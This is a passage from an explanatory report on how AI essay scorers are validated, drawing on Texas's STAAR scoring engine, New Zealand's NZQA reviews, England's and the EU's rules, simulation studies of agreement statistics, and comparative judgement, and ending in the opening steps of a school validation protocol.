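All these comparisons treat the human scores as fair. Suppose raters on a science test take an average of 0.4 points off English learners' answers because of grammar, although the rubric covers only science. An AI scorer trained on the raters' scores learns to do the same. Its group SMD is zero, its scores match the humans' at every level, and its QWK is high. A fairer scorer that ignored grammar would give English learners an average of 0.4 points more than the raters do. With a standard deviation of 0.8, that scorer's group SMD would be 0.50, and it would fail the fairness check.

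Human raters respond to things they should ignore. Tate's team cites earlier research in which handwriting and English proficiency affected human scores. Walsh and Ivan cite a study in which spelling errors made a large difference to trained raters. In their own test, the AI scorer's average hardly changed until they had altered more than 30% of the characters, which left the text barely legible. On a test where spelling shouldn't count, an AI scorer that disagrees with human raters because they penalize spelling errors may be fairer than they are.

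Gaps between groups in human scores don't prove that raters are biased. The ASAP 2.0 raters had anti-bias training, and Burleigh and colleagues note that the difference between Black and Asian students' scores may reflect unequal schooling. Agreement statistics can't distinguish rater bias from the effects of unequal schooling, so developers need evidence from outside the scoring process.

One source is another measure of the same skill, such as a different writing test or grades in a later writing course. Take the AI scorer in Table A, which had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores whose reliability was assumed to be 0.70. Suppose those human scores have a correlation of 0.50 with students' grades a year later. If the AI scorer differs from the true scores only by random error, its own correlation with the grades should be about:

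0.72 × 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.51

A result of 0.40 would suggest that the AI scorer misses something that links the raters' scores to later writing, while 0.60 would suggest that it measures something useful that the raters miss. However, if the teachers who gave the later grades also favour long essays, a scorer that relies on length will look better than it should. A good outside measure should not share the suspected flaw. For a science test, the multiple-choice section is a useful check because a student's grammar cannot affect the marking.

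Outside measures can also help check whether the AI treats student groups fairly. If English learners later get higher science grades than other students with the same AI score, the AI has probably underrated them. The higher grades could also reflect faster improvement in their English since the AI scored them, so a test taken in the same month is clearer evidence than grades a year later.

To test a suspected bias directly, specialists could rewrite a sample of learners' science answers in standard English without changing the science, then have human raters and the AI score both versions without being told which is which. If the raters give the rewritten answers higher scores and the AI doesn't, its disagreement with the raters on the originals is evidence in the AI's favour.

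## How do large testing programmes check their AI scorers?

In spring 2024, Texas used an automated engine to score 9,690,388 written answers to its state reading and language arts tests. Human raters also scored about 28% of them, and the human scores replaced the engine's. The engine alone scored the other 7 million.

Cambium Assessment, one of Texas's testing contractors, supplies the scoring engine. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how Cambium trained and checked it on 24 questions. Students in each of eight grades wrote one essay and two short answers, one worth one point and the other worth two. The state adds two raters' scores for each essay, so the engine had to predict totals of 0–6 for ideas and 0–4 for language conventions.

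### Three routes to a human rater

Cambium sent answers to human raters for three reasons:

- **Random check.** A random 10% of answers went to humans, whatever the engine made of them.
- **Unusual answers.** These included answers full of words the engine had not met in training, very short essays that it scored above the minimum, and essays on which its two internal models differed by more than a point. Expert raters scored them.
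- **Low confidence.** A statistical model estimated how likely the engine's score was to match a human's. Answers in the bottom 10% went to a human.

The raters did not see the engine's scores. According to the report's introduction, the engine alone scored 72.2% of answers and 28.2% were sent to humans. These shares add up to more than 100% because the 72.2% covers only short answers, as the counts in the report's tables show.

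| | Short answers | Essays | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 6,467,813 | 3,222,575 | 9,690,388 |
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Unusual | 1.6% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| **Sent to a human** | **27.8%** | **29.2%** | **28.2%** |
| **Engine only** | **72.2%** | **70.8%** | **71.8%** |

The low-confidence share is well above 10% because Cambium used two versions of the engine, and each flagged its own bottom tenth.

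### Retraining on the live test

Cambium trained the first version of the engine on answers from field tests in 2022 and 2023. Students might write differently in a live test, and raters might apply the rubric differently, so Cambium retrained the engine on the new answers and rescored everything. Cambium calls this "in-window" retraining, although it happened a few days after testing closed on 19 April. For later years, Cambium aimed to get human scores back earlier so that it could retrain sooner.

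The retraining data were the random-check answers from the first wave of students whose human scores were ready. Cambium used 70% of these answers to train the models, 15% to combine the models' outputs and 15% to test the result.

### Acceptance rules and daily monitoring

For short answers, Cambium applied the 2012 limits on degradation (0.10) and SMD (0.15). It also required the engine's exact agreement with the human score to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two humans.

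The total score for an essay combines both raters' scores, so there was no second human total to compare it with. Cambium instead required a QWK of at least 0.70 and applied the same SMD limit. Two raters' QWK for ideas averaged 0.77 in the random check, and at that level of agreement a scorer as accurate as a third human rater would reach about 0.82 against their combined score. An engine could therefore pass while being clearly worse than a single rater. The engine's QWK averaged 0.88, so the low threshold did no harm.

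During testing, the agency received four reports a day. They covered the share of answers taking each route, the engine's agreement with humans in the random check, its agreement on all three kinds of routed answers, and the low-confidence answers in more detail. A sudden rise in unusual answers or a fall in agreement on one question would have shown up while raters were still at work.

### Results by question

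All 24 questions met the rules in the random check. The next table compares exact agreement, averaged over the eight grades, with agreement on low-confidence answers.

| | Two humans, random check | Engine and human, random check | Two humans, low confidence | Engine and human, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, 1 point | 94% | 96% | 88% | 85% |
| Short answers, 2 points | 76% | 79% | 69% | 60% |
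| Essays, ideas (0–6) | – | 54% | – | 38% |
| Essays, conventions (0–4) | – | 58% | – | 38% |

The confidence model identified responses that the engine scored less reliably. Across short answers, the engine's exact agreement with human raters fell from 87% to 73% when its confidence was low, while agreement between two human raters fell only from 85% to 79%. The engine also rarely gave extreme scores to low-confidence responses. In grade 9, human raters gave full marks for conventions to 18% of the low-confidence essays, while the engine gave full marks to 1%.

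In the random check, the engine's score for ideas differed from the human total by at least two points on about one essay in ten. Cambium set no target for this rate or for exact agreement on essays.

The SMD rule missed some large differences too. On the grade 5 essay, the engine's average score for ideas was 1.75 and the humans' was 1.73, but the humans gave 47% of the essays a zero and the engine gave 38%. In grade 7, errors also cancelled between the engine's two models. One scored conventions slightly too low, and the other scored them 0.23 standard deviations too high, which is over the SMD limit. Their combined score was only 0.07 standard deviations too high.

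### What the random check can and cannot show

The random check is the best evidence in the Texas design. Cambium could not choose easy answers for it, and it includes answers the engine scored with high confidence, where nobody would otherwise have noticed a mistake. The low-confidence results cannot replace it because they cover only answers the engine was expected to score incorrectly.

The random check probably makes the scores that students received look slightly worse than they were, because it includes low-confidence essays, for which the engine's score was not the final score. These made up about a fifth of the essays eligible for the check. Excluding them would raise exact agreement for ideas from 54% to roughly 58%.

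A more serious problem is that Cambium tested the engine partly on its own training data. The published results for the random check cover all 917,312 usable answers, including the 231,781 that Cambium set aside for retraining. Cambium had used up to 85% of those to build the engine, so up to about a fifth of the test answers were also training data. The 15% that it held back are a cleaner test, and one question, the two-point question in grade 10, failed on them. The engine agreed with human raters 77.0% of the time, 7.1 percentage points less often than two humans agreed with each other. The same question passed the full random check, with a gap of 4.6 points. The overlap with the training data may explain some of the improvement. Cambium could have settled this by publishing results for the random answers it had not used at all.

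The engine may score the held-back answers more accurately than it would score answers in general. Cambium notes that most of the short answers it received for retraining were ones on which two raters had agreed, and such clear-cut answers are easier to score.

Cambium also removed unusual answers before calculating agreement. These made up only 1% of the random check, and humans decided the final scores for most of them, so the effect on the averages must be small. But the agreement figures therefore don't measure how badly the engine does on unusual answers. Cambium publishes the experts' scores for these answers but not the engine's. The experts' scores varied widely, with 34% of the grade 10 essays in this group getting a zero for ideas and 17% getting at least 4 out of 6.

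### The automatic zeros

A much larger group never reached the random check. Before any routing, the software gave an automatic zero to blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers written mainly in Spanish, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays in which at least 80% of the text matched the reading passage or the instructions. About 10% of all essays, and nearly 16% of those in grade 3, got a zero this way. The engine-only share in the table above already includes them.

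Most of these zeros are probably right, since eight words are unlikely to earn a point for an essay. But the agency and Cambium chose the cut-offs using the previous year's data, and the 2024 results include no human scores for the zeros. Having raters score a small random sample of them would have shown how often a rater disagreed with the zero.

Cambium also checked fairness by comparing results for girls and boys, for Black, Latino and White students, for economically disadvantaged students, and for emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. Every question met the rules for every group except the two-point question in grade 10 that had failed on the held-back answers. It missed the exact-agreement rule for boys and for emergent bilingual students. The largest SMD for essays was in grade 3, where the engine scored White students' conventions 0.15 standard deviations below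 the human average. The difference for emergent bilingual students was 0.08, so the engine slightly narrowed the gap between the two groups.

These comparisons leave out every student with an automatic zero. In grades 6 to 10, the random check included 53,197 answers to the two-point question from emergent bilingual students but only 45,034 of their essays, 15% fewer. For all other students, the difference was 6%. Automatic zeros are the most likely reason, which suggests that emergent bilingual students got them more than twice as often as other students. The zeros may all be deserved, but a fairness check that excludes them cannot establish whether they are.

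### Complaints about zeros

Texas first used this kind of scoring for its December 2023 tests. The Dallas Morning News reported in early 2024 that far more written answers had received zeros than in the previous spring, and some district leaders suspected that the scoring engine was the cause. The agency attributed the difference to the students, since many who test in December are retaking an exam they failed.

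The spring 2024 results give the agency some support. In the random check, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than human raters did in all eight grades. However, that check covered different students and questions, and it excluded the automatic zeros. Human raters would have to rescore a random sample of the December zeros to settle the matter.

### Who does the checking

Cambium built and trained the engine, helped to choose which answers humans would see, calculated the agreement statistics and judged the results "accurate, reliable, and fair". The arrangement has some safeguards. Pearson, a different contractor, supplied the data on human scoring, the agency saw the results daily, and a technical advisory committee recommended the retraining. The published tables are detailed enough for an outsider to find the problems described above. But Cambium was evaluating its own engine, and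 an independent evaluator would probably have questioned the decision to report results that include training data.

### New Zealand's two outside reviews

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) instead commissioned two outside reviews. It uses automated scoring for a writing test that counts towards students' qualifications. A commercial system produced the live scores in 2025 while NZQA developed its own replacement, a fine-tuned language model based on Microsoft's DeBERTa. Both reviews examined this replacement before NZQA put it into full use.

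*NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) compared NZQA's model with human markers on 37,469 essays from May 2025. Each essay had separate scores for accuracy, content, language and structure. On average, the model and the human markers gave exactly the same score 80% of the time, and nearly all their scores were within one point of each other. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) averaged 0.717.

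*AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026), a technical review by the software company ClearPoint, used data from the same test and found QWKs from 0.81 to 0.87. ClearPoint calls its calculation a lightweight check and refers readers to the other review for the authoritative figures.

Different filters could explain most of the gap. Dong and colleagues removed blank essays and merged scores of 0 and 1. ClearPoint's dataset had 1,220 more records. Suppose that these were all blank essays and that the human and the model both gave them 0. Adding them barely changes the average squared error, but it makes the scores much more spread out:

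without the blank essays: QWK = 1 − 0.21 / 0.74 = 0.72

with the blank essays: QWK = 1 − 0.20 / 1.13 = 0.82

Recognising 1,220 blank pages would thus raise QWK by 0.10, although it takes no ability to judge writing. ClearPoint warns that NZQA had not documented how to treat zeros and low-confidence scores, so results from different years might not be comparable. ClearPoint's own report gives the QWK for content as 0.86 in most places but 0.92 in one table.

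Dong and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with human markers more closely than human markers usually agree with each other. They take usual human agreement to be a QWK of about 0.6, based on published research and a trial of a different writing test. The comparison is weak because nobody measured how well two markers agreed on these essays.

Human markers had scored only the essays close to the pass mark, so the sample was not random either. It makes sense to study these essays closely, because mistakes on them are the most likely to change a student's result. But the review gives little information about how the model scores very good or very bad writing. It also leaves out the most useful measure for a pass/fail test, which is how often the model and the human would reach the same decision.

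### Top scores, halo effects and cut-off text

The New Zealand model rarely gave the top score. Its cross-tables show that human markers gave a 4 on one of the four qualities 7,258 times, and the model agreed only 1,085 times, or 15%, down from 36% in the 2024 pilot. Average QWK rose from 0.615 to 0.717 over the same period, so anyone tracking QWK alone would have missed this decline.

Dong and colleagues argue that the shortage of 4s doesn't indicate a limitation, because most of the 2025 essays were near the pass mark. This explains why human markers gave fewer 4s, but not why the model missed 85% of the 4s they did give. Some of these 4s were probably generous, since an essay near the pass mark is unlikely to be outstanding in any respect. Still, the review sensibly recommends adding more essays scored 4 to the training data.

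The model also had trouble telling the four qualities apart. Its scores for content, language and structure correlated with one another at 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for human markers. Random errors in the human scores account for some of the difference, but the rest looks like a halo effect. Students would learn little from the model's scores about whether to work on structure or language.

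Six essays had scores more than two points apart. The reviewers read them and found that a fault in the delivery software had sent the model only part of each text. The scoring was reasonable for the text the model received. NZQA has since added checks intended to catch such cases and pass them to human markers.

ClearPoint found that NZQA doesn't receive a final copy of each essay. Instead, NZQA reconstructs the essay from snapshots taken every 30 seconds to five minutes. If the reconstruction misses a student's last paragraph, the human marker and the model may both score the same incomplete essay. Their scores would then agree, so no agreement statistic would reveal the mistake.

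Even rounding can affect results. The model's scores have two decimal places, and the programming languages Python and R round halves to the nearest even number by default, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. Dong and colleagues recommend a consistent rule and used ordinary rounding in their analysis.

### Group results in New Zealand

Dong and colleagues found no evidence of bias by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic background. For every group, the model's average score was within 0.1 points of the human average. Exact agreement was almost the same for boys (80%) and girls (79%). QWK was higher for boys (0.74) than for girls (0.67), probably because the boys' scores were more spread out.

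Some of the other figures are inconsistent. Every essay in the dataset was by either a Māori or a non-Māori student, so exact agreement for those two groups should average about 80%, as it does for boys and girls, but it is 74% for both. The split between Pacific and non-Pacific students has the same problem. The review contains no explanation for the difference, which could come from another change in rounding or filtering. The comparison within each pair is still reassuring, provided the reviewers treated both groups the same way.

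### What the reviewers recommended

The two reviews reach compatible conclusions about different things. Dong and colleagues judge the marking good enough for wider use if humans review low-confidence and borderline essays, and if NZQA keeps checking the model on new questions and for each student group. ClearPoint calls the model an effective proof of concept but found that much of what surrounds it was missing:

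- NZQA had not defined what results the model must achieve before going live.
- It had no system for noticing if accuracy declined or if students' writing changed.
- It had no written procedure for returning to an earlier version after a bad update.
- Staff had to transfer low-confidence flags by hand.
- Nobody had properly tested the component that explains scores.

ClearPoint also reports that a filter for off-topic essays had 100% precision in a test on 1,000 samples, meaning that every essay it flagged was off topic. Precision doesn't measure how many off-topic essays the filter missed.

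NZQA accepted the recommendations of both reviews. Its outside reviewers found problems that agreement statistics alone would have missed, mainly because they could read the essays, inspect the code and question the staff. Texas has a random sample of ordinary answers from across the whole range of scores, which New Zealand lacks. A programme with both an outside review and a random sample would have much stronger evidence than a programme with only one.

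### England's regulator

In Texas, the engine alone scored seven answers in ten. England bans AI-only scoring in regulated qualifications, so neither system could be the sole marker there. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* traces the ban to Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which begins "A person who undertakes marking". The ban also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

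Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) states that AI is "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It describes checking human marking and training new markers as more promising uses of AI. One concern it raises is appeals. When a student challenges an exam mark, the reviewer needs to know why the marker gave it, but an AI's explanation may be unreliable or missing.

Ofqual has not permanently ruled out AI marking. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for it under the right conditions, but argues that the evidence must be specific to each qualification, its students and its question types. By that standard, a good result on Texan essays would not justify using the same engine for an English literature exam.

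She leaves open how much human involvement is enough. A human could mark every answer alongside the AI, mark a sample, or only monitor the statistics. The AI saves less money as humans do more of the marking. Williamson also advises programmes to monitor the human and AI marking in combination. Texas did a simple version of this, comparing the average final score for all students with the average human score in the random check. For essays, the two averages never differed by more than 0.10 points.

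### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, though it doesn't ban AI-only scoring. Suppliers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also state its accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for users. The Act sets no minimum QWK or other pass mark for scoring, so a supplier could choose a flattering statistic and still comply.

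A system may be exempt from the Act's high-risk rules if it only checks finished human marking for inconsistencies. The Act's introductory text gives the example of software that compares a teacher's marks with the teacher's own earlier pattern and flags possible inconsistencies. Systems that produce the marks are generally not exempt.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Schools and suppliers should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to them.

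## Should AI scorers be judged by a fixed set of quantitative tests?

With a fixed set of tests, the school and the developer would agree in advance on which statistics to use, how to calculate them and what result each one has to reach. Suppliers could no longer choose which accuracy figures to publish, as the EU's AI Act lets them. The main argument for fixed tests is that AI scorers have a handful of well-known faults, and no single statistic detects them all.

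### A test for each known fault

Yandi (2026), in *Operating characteristics of agreement metrics in AI-based scoring*, built these faults into simulated scores. Each simulated student had a true score, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The human score was the true score plus a random error. The AI score was the true score plus an error of its own and some combination of five faults:

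- **Constant bias:** every AI score is half a point too high or too low.
- **Inflated spread:** the AI scorer's random errors are almost twice as large as the human rater's.
- **Compression:** every AI score moves 40% of the way towards the middle.
- **Class imbalance:** the scores are lopsided, with many AI scores pushed down and a few pushed up.
- **Group offset:** half of the students, chosen at random, get a bonus of 0.30.

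Yandi then converted all the scores to a 0–4 scale. The three sample sizes brought the total to 216 conditions, and Yandi ran each one 5,000 times.

Each fault's effect is easiest to see before scores are converted to whole points. The next table puts Yandi's settings into the standard formulas, one fault at a time. It omits class imbalance because the paper doesn't state the size of the shifts.

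| Fault | QWK | Correlation | SMD | AI spread ÷ human spread | Difference in SMD between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Constant bias (+0.5) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Inflated spread | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0 | 1.23 | 0 |
| Compression | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Group offset | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 1.01 | 0.27 |

A QWK threshold of 0.70 detects only the inflated spread. The usual SMD limit of 0.15 detects the constant bias, and comparing the two spreads detects the compression. Only a comparison between the groups detects the group offset, which lowers QWK by just 0.01 and leaves the overall SMD within the limit, even though half of the students gain more than a quarter of a standard deviation.

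Yandi's results on the 0–4 scale are similar. With 1,000 students, QWK averaged 0.74 when the scorer had no fault, 0.66 when it was half a point too harsh on everyone, and 0.58 with the largest random errors. Yandi required a QWK of at least 0.60 and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters. Two humans would also agree at about 0.74 in this model, so the harsh scorer would typically pass. Agreement within one point was even less useful, because it averaged above Yandi's pass mark of 70% at every level of bias and random error.

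Across all the conditions, compression cut the odds of passing the QWK test by about 62% and class imbalance cut them by 71%. The group offset raised the odds by 11%, probably because it partly corrected scorers that were too harsh on everyone, while most of the lenient scorers were already failing. Plots of the differences between AI and human scores did show the offset when Yandi looked at each group separately.

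### Several statistics can amount to one test

Yandi also concludes that Krippendorff's alpha is much stricter than QWK or the intraclass correlation (ICC), but the paper's tables contradict this. The stated pass mark for alpha is 0.67. With 1,000 students and no faults, alpha averaged 0.74, yet almost none of the 5,000 runs passed. The published pass rates fit a mark of 0.80. When Yandi applied a mark of 0.70 to all three statistics, ICC passed 21.1% of the time, alpha 20.9% and QWK 20.3%. The tables also contradict the paper's advice to prefer ICC when random errors are large, because ICC and QWK fall almost together.

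A developer can therefore report three statistics that measure almost the same thing. On whole-number scores, Lin's concordance correlation equals QWK, and ICC can be nearly the same. *Scoring Students’ Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), an article from the business-school association AACSB, describes a comparison of AI and human scores that used all three. It presents them as a more complete view of agreement than any single statistic could give. Replacing two of them with SMD and a comparison of student groups would have added much more information for no more work.

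### What existing frameworks require

The 2012 framework by Williamson and colleagues is best known for its thresholds, but it asks for five kinds of evidence:

- the scorer suits the purpose of the test
- its scores agree with human scores
- its scores are related to independent measures of the same skill
- its scores hold up across different tasks and versions of the test
- the consequences are acceptable for students as a whole and for each group.

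*Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) gives the examples of a developer who compares what the scorer measures with the criteria in the rubric, and a testing agency that tells score users about the scorer's strengths and limitations.

ETS uses many of the same statistics but rejects a "one-size-fits-all" threshold. It treats a missed threshold as a warning, which the programme weighs against other evidence. In one of its worked cases, tasks that missed the 0.80 threshold were set aside for further analysis rather than rejected outright. ETS suggests a somewhat lower QWK threshold for 0–1 and 0–2 scales, where QWK tends to be lower. It also allows a scorer to fall short of 0.70 on PRMSE, its preferred measure, if the stakes are low, the task carries little weight and other evidence supports the scorer.

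In *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, Lorié and Dadey (2026) advise American state education agencies to use scoring systems that give identical answers identical scores. They say agencies should validate a system against human ratings, check it for bias and introduce it gradually. Agencies should also control the software, which rules out sending students' answers to a public chatbot. Lorié and Dadey don't set a minimum level of agreement between AI and human scores.

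| Framework | Evidence required | Numbers given | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson and colleagues | Five areas, from purpose to consequences | Agreement, shortfall from human raters, difference in averages | Purpose, independent measures, other tasks, wider consequences |
| ETS | Several statistics, group comparisons, evidence about what the scorer measures, continued human checks | PRMSE between 0.70 and 0.95; group differences of no more than 0.10 or 0.15 | Where to set the threshold in that range, and what to do when a scorer misses it |
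| Lorié and Dadey | Identical scores for identical answers, validation, bias testing, local control, gradual introduction | None for agreement | How much disagreement or bias is acceptable |

The frameworks are largely compatible. A state could use the conditions from Lorié and Dadey to decide which systems to consider, then set thresholds within ETS's range. But no framework provides a complete set of tests that a school could apply without expert help, and quantitative tests supply only a small part of the evidence needed to satisfy the frameworks.

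### When a threshold becomes a target

A developer can often reach a required QWK of 0.70 without scoring any essay more accurately. It can be enough to add two human scores instead of averaging them, include blank pages in the calculation, or give longer essays higher scores. Developers are more tempted to use such methods when more depends on reaching the threshold.

The risk of manipulation is a good reason to distrust a single threshold, but a weaker argument against a well-designed set of tests. The rules can state which human score to use and how to treat blanks, and someone other than the developer can hold the test answers. A second measure can also expose a trick that improves the first, as when a program that scores by length alone gets nearly the same QWK as the AI scorer. Leaving everything to judgement doesn't prevent manipulation, because a developer with no fixed rules can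 pick the most flattering statistic after seeing the results.

Adding more tests makes a good scorer more likely to fail at least one. Suppose it has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests. Its chance of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a school that requires a pass on every test will reject about four good scorers in ten. ETS's checkpoints avoid this, but they let a developer explain away a real failure. ETS asks programmes to document whether they will apply each threshold strictly or treat it as a warning. It would make sense to be strict about faults that directly harm students, such as a large difference between groups, and to require a written reason for overlooking any other failure.

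### What the numbers leave out

Critics also argue that quantitative tests draw attention away from what the scores measure. The history of the 2012 framework gives this argument some support. Under the framework, developers should provide evidence about purpose, independent measures and consequences, but most have adopted only its threshold for agreement. A school that sees that a scorer has passed every test may not ask whether the rubric describes good writing.

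One reply is that a framework can rule out using a strong result in one area to make up for a missing one elsewhere. Burstein and LaFlair describe the interpretation of a test score as a chain of assumptions. The scoring must be appropriate and unbiased, the score must be consistent, and it must give some indication of how the student would perform outside the test. If the scoring is biased, the whole argument fails, however good the evidence for the later steps. On this view, a QWK of 0.90 supports one assumption but cannot make up for the failure of another.

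Practical tests can also answer some questions about what a scorer measures. In 2002, Powers and colleagues at ETS invited people to write essays to trick an early version of e-rater, and found that features such as length and repetition could affect its scores. ETS researchers later developed ways to flag essays written in bad faith. A framework can require a trial like the 2002 one as easily as it can require a QWK.

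Such trials are more important for language models, because a model's design reveals so little about what it measures. But no statistic can show that a rubric is good, so teachers have to read the rubric and a sample of scored essays. A framework should require their written judgement alongside the figures.

### Schools with little data and few staff

Even if the tests are good, an ordinary school may not be able to run them. If two teachers each spend five minutes on 300 essays, they need 50 hours between them before anyone calculates a statistic. A smaller sample would take less time but can give the wrong answer. Few schools also have anyone on staff who could estimate PRMSE.

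Yandi's simulation shows how often this happens. One simulated AI scorer had no added faults and made errors as large as the human rater's, so it should have passed, although Yandi counts its passes as errors. It failed the QWK test 26% of the time with 100 students, 9% with 300, and less than 1% with 1,000. A school that tests an AI scorer on 100 essays could easily reject one that is as accurate as its teachers.

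A small sample can still reveal large faults. If the AI scorer in Table A had scored only 100 essays, the 95% margin of error for its SMD would be about 0.14. That is enough to detect a scorer that is half a standard deviation too harsh, but not to confirm that a scorer with an SMD of −0.04 is within the 0.15 limit. Comparing groups takes far more data. With 50 students in each of two groups, the margin of error for the difference between their SMDs is about 0.28, which is larger than the group offset in the simulation. Reducing it to 0.10 would take about 800 essays in total.

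Schools should not have to do all the testing themselves. A vendor, a state or a group of schools can run the large study, and each school can check a small local sample for obvious problems. A fixed list of tests makes this easier. Lorié and Dadey expect states to negotiate the use of AI through requests for proposals and changes to contracts, and a state can write a list of required results into either. A headteacher with no statistical training can send the same list to a vendor and see which figures the vendor leaves out.

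### Scholars who reject machine scoring altogether

Some writing scholars would object to an AI scorer even if it passed every test. In a 2024 essay on two decades of automated scoring, Aull considers how it "constructs student writing and writers", meaning what it implies writing is. If writing is an attempt to reach a reader, a student who writes for software is doing something else, and a higher QWK does not address that objection. The blog post *On Agreeing with AI* objects more generally to using agreement between people and AI to decide when AI is appropriate for making decisions, with the assessment of stroke patients as its example.

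The tests can't refute this objection, because they only measure how well a machine scores. A school has to first decide whether a machine should score the essays, and passing every test is not a reason to adopt one. The objection is strongest when no person will ever read the essay, and weaker when the AI checks a teacher's score or gives feedback on an extra draft that nobody would otherwise have time to read.

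Part of the objection can also be tested. Researchers can compare students' writing before and after they learn that software will score it, to see whether they write differently. Agreement statistics don't capture such a change, but it fits within the 2012 framework's area of consequences.

### Comparative judgement as another yardstick

All these tests compare AI scores with scores that people gave using a rubric. Comparative judgement replaces the rubric with a simpler task, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and chooses the better one. After many judges have compared many pairs, a statistical model places every piece on a single scale. In the usual model, if two pieces have the values *a* and *b*:

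probability that a judge prefers the first = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the pieces are equally good, each has a 50% chance. If the first is one unit better, its chance is 73%, and if it is two units better, 88%.

Comparing pieces of work avoids two of the problems with ordinary scoring. A harsh judge and a lenient judge can make the same choice, so differences in severity disappear. Judges also have no safe middle score to give, which removes one source of compression. But the scale only ranks the pieces, so a school that needs grades must still decide where each grade begins.

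No More Marking, a British company, sells comparative judgement to schools and has added AI judges. In its current model, AI makes 90% of the judgements and people make 10%. *The black box of AI assessment* reports that two people choose the same piece of creative writing about 85% of the time, while the AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. Christodoulou, the company's director of education, and Wheadon, its chief executive, wrote the article, which also offers readers free credits to try the system. Independent researchers should therefore repeat the comparison.

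The agreement figures also depend on which pieces the judges compare. Under the model above, two independent judges would agree on 61% of pairs one unit apart, 79% of pairs two units apart and 91% of pairs three units apart. The AI's agreement rate could therefore be much lower for a class of similar pupils than for a group with a wide range of ability. QWK is hard to compare between classes for the same reason.

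Christodoulou and Wheadon offer further evidence that AI judges reward the same qualities as human judges. The AI's results improve as children get older, quickly at first and then more slowly, as expected. Pupils' results were also about as consistent from one session to the next in schools that used AI judges as in schools that used human ones. These findings are encouraging, but a judge that relies heavily on length could produce them too, because older children usually write more and a child who writes a lot one year will probably do so the next. In the American school essays that Rangel and Davalos studied, always choosing the longer of two essays would match the human ranking for roughly three pairs in four. Christodoulou and Wheadon mention length as an extreme example of something an AI could measure reliably without measuring quality. Publishing the agreement rate for a judge that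 always picks the longer piece would show how much better their AI does.

Christodoulou also reads the largest disagreements after each assessment. She reports that most come from a person pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. If so, some of the gap between 82% and 85% reflects human mistakes. She has not found a way to trick the AI judges, but the company still plans to try. It has not yet compared the AI's results with reading or mathematics tests, or found out whether teaching changes when pupils know that an AI is judging them.

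Comparative judgement could be most useful for testing other AI scorers. RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists*, a blog post from another vendor, argues for checking AI against a human consensus on quality rather than any one marker. This is sound in principle, but people have to make the judgements behind the consensus. Testing a scorer against a scale on which AI made 90% of the judgements would mostly measure whether one AI agrees with another.

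The remaining 10% is enough for a rough check on the AI judges. In No More Marking's model, human judges see each piece twice, so a year group of 300 pupils produces about 300 human comparisons. That gives an agreement rate of 82.5% a margin of error of about four percentage points. The school would notice if the AI judges made serious errors, but it couldn't tell whether they agreed with its teachers slightly less often than the teachers agreed with one another.

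## What should a validation protocol for AI scoring in schools contain?

The order of the checks matters because some provide little evidence if a school does them late. A developer who sees the results before setting the pass marks can choose marks that fit them, and a teacher who has seen the AI's score may give a similar one. The protocol therefore sets out eight steps in order. Some of its pass marks come from published sources. Others are labelled "proposal", and schools are free to dispute them.

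### Step 1: State what the scores are for

The school writes down which decision the scores affect, who can overrule them, and which points on the scale matter most. In the earlier example, a school admits students to an advanced writing course on a score of 3. A student who should get a 3 but is given a 2 loses a place, whereas confusing a 0 with a 1 doesn't change who is admitted. QWK gives both mistakes the same weight, so the school needs to look at the top of the scale separately.

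ETS also asks programmes to document the situations in which the scorer should not be used. For this school, these situations might include scoring other year groups and new kinds of question.

### Step 2: Fix the model version, the prompt and the rubric

The school tests the model version and its settings, the prompt, the rubric, any example answers, and the rounding rule together as one scorer. Changing any of these creates a different scorer, and the old results may not apply to it. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) argue that prompted models need more evidence than older scorers because nobody can trace how they reach a score. The evidence they list includes a record of the prompting strategy and the reasons for choosing the model.

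A school can't always keep using the same version of a model. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared 12 language models on 2,377 Brazilian and American essays, and one model became unavailable partway through because its provider had classed it as "legacy". A contract should therefore specify the version and how long the vendor will keep it running.

The protocol should include a small pilot of the rubric before the main trial. This could expose criteria that are hard to score consistently before teachers spend weeks scoring with them. In the business-school comparison that AACSB published, one criterion combined assumptions, biases, other perspectives and ethics in a single score. Agreement on that criterion was weaker, both between humans and between humans and the AI, and the company has since rewritten it.

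### Step 3: Set the pass marks before seeing any results

A validation protocol should state in advance how many data sets a model must succeed on. Before data collection, *LLM Judges as Raters* registered a test of whether language models were as accurate as a second trained rater, but the plan didn't say on how many of the four American essay sets a model had to succeed. The best model beat the human benchmark on one set and missed it on three. The paper counted this as a failure, but a vendor could have announced a success under the same plan.

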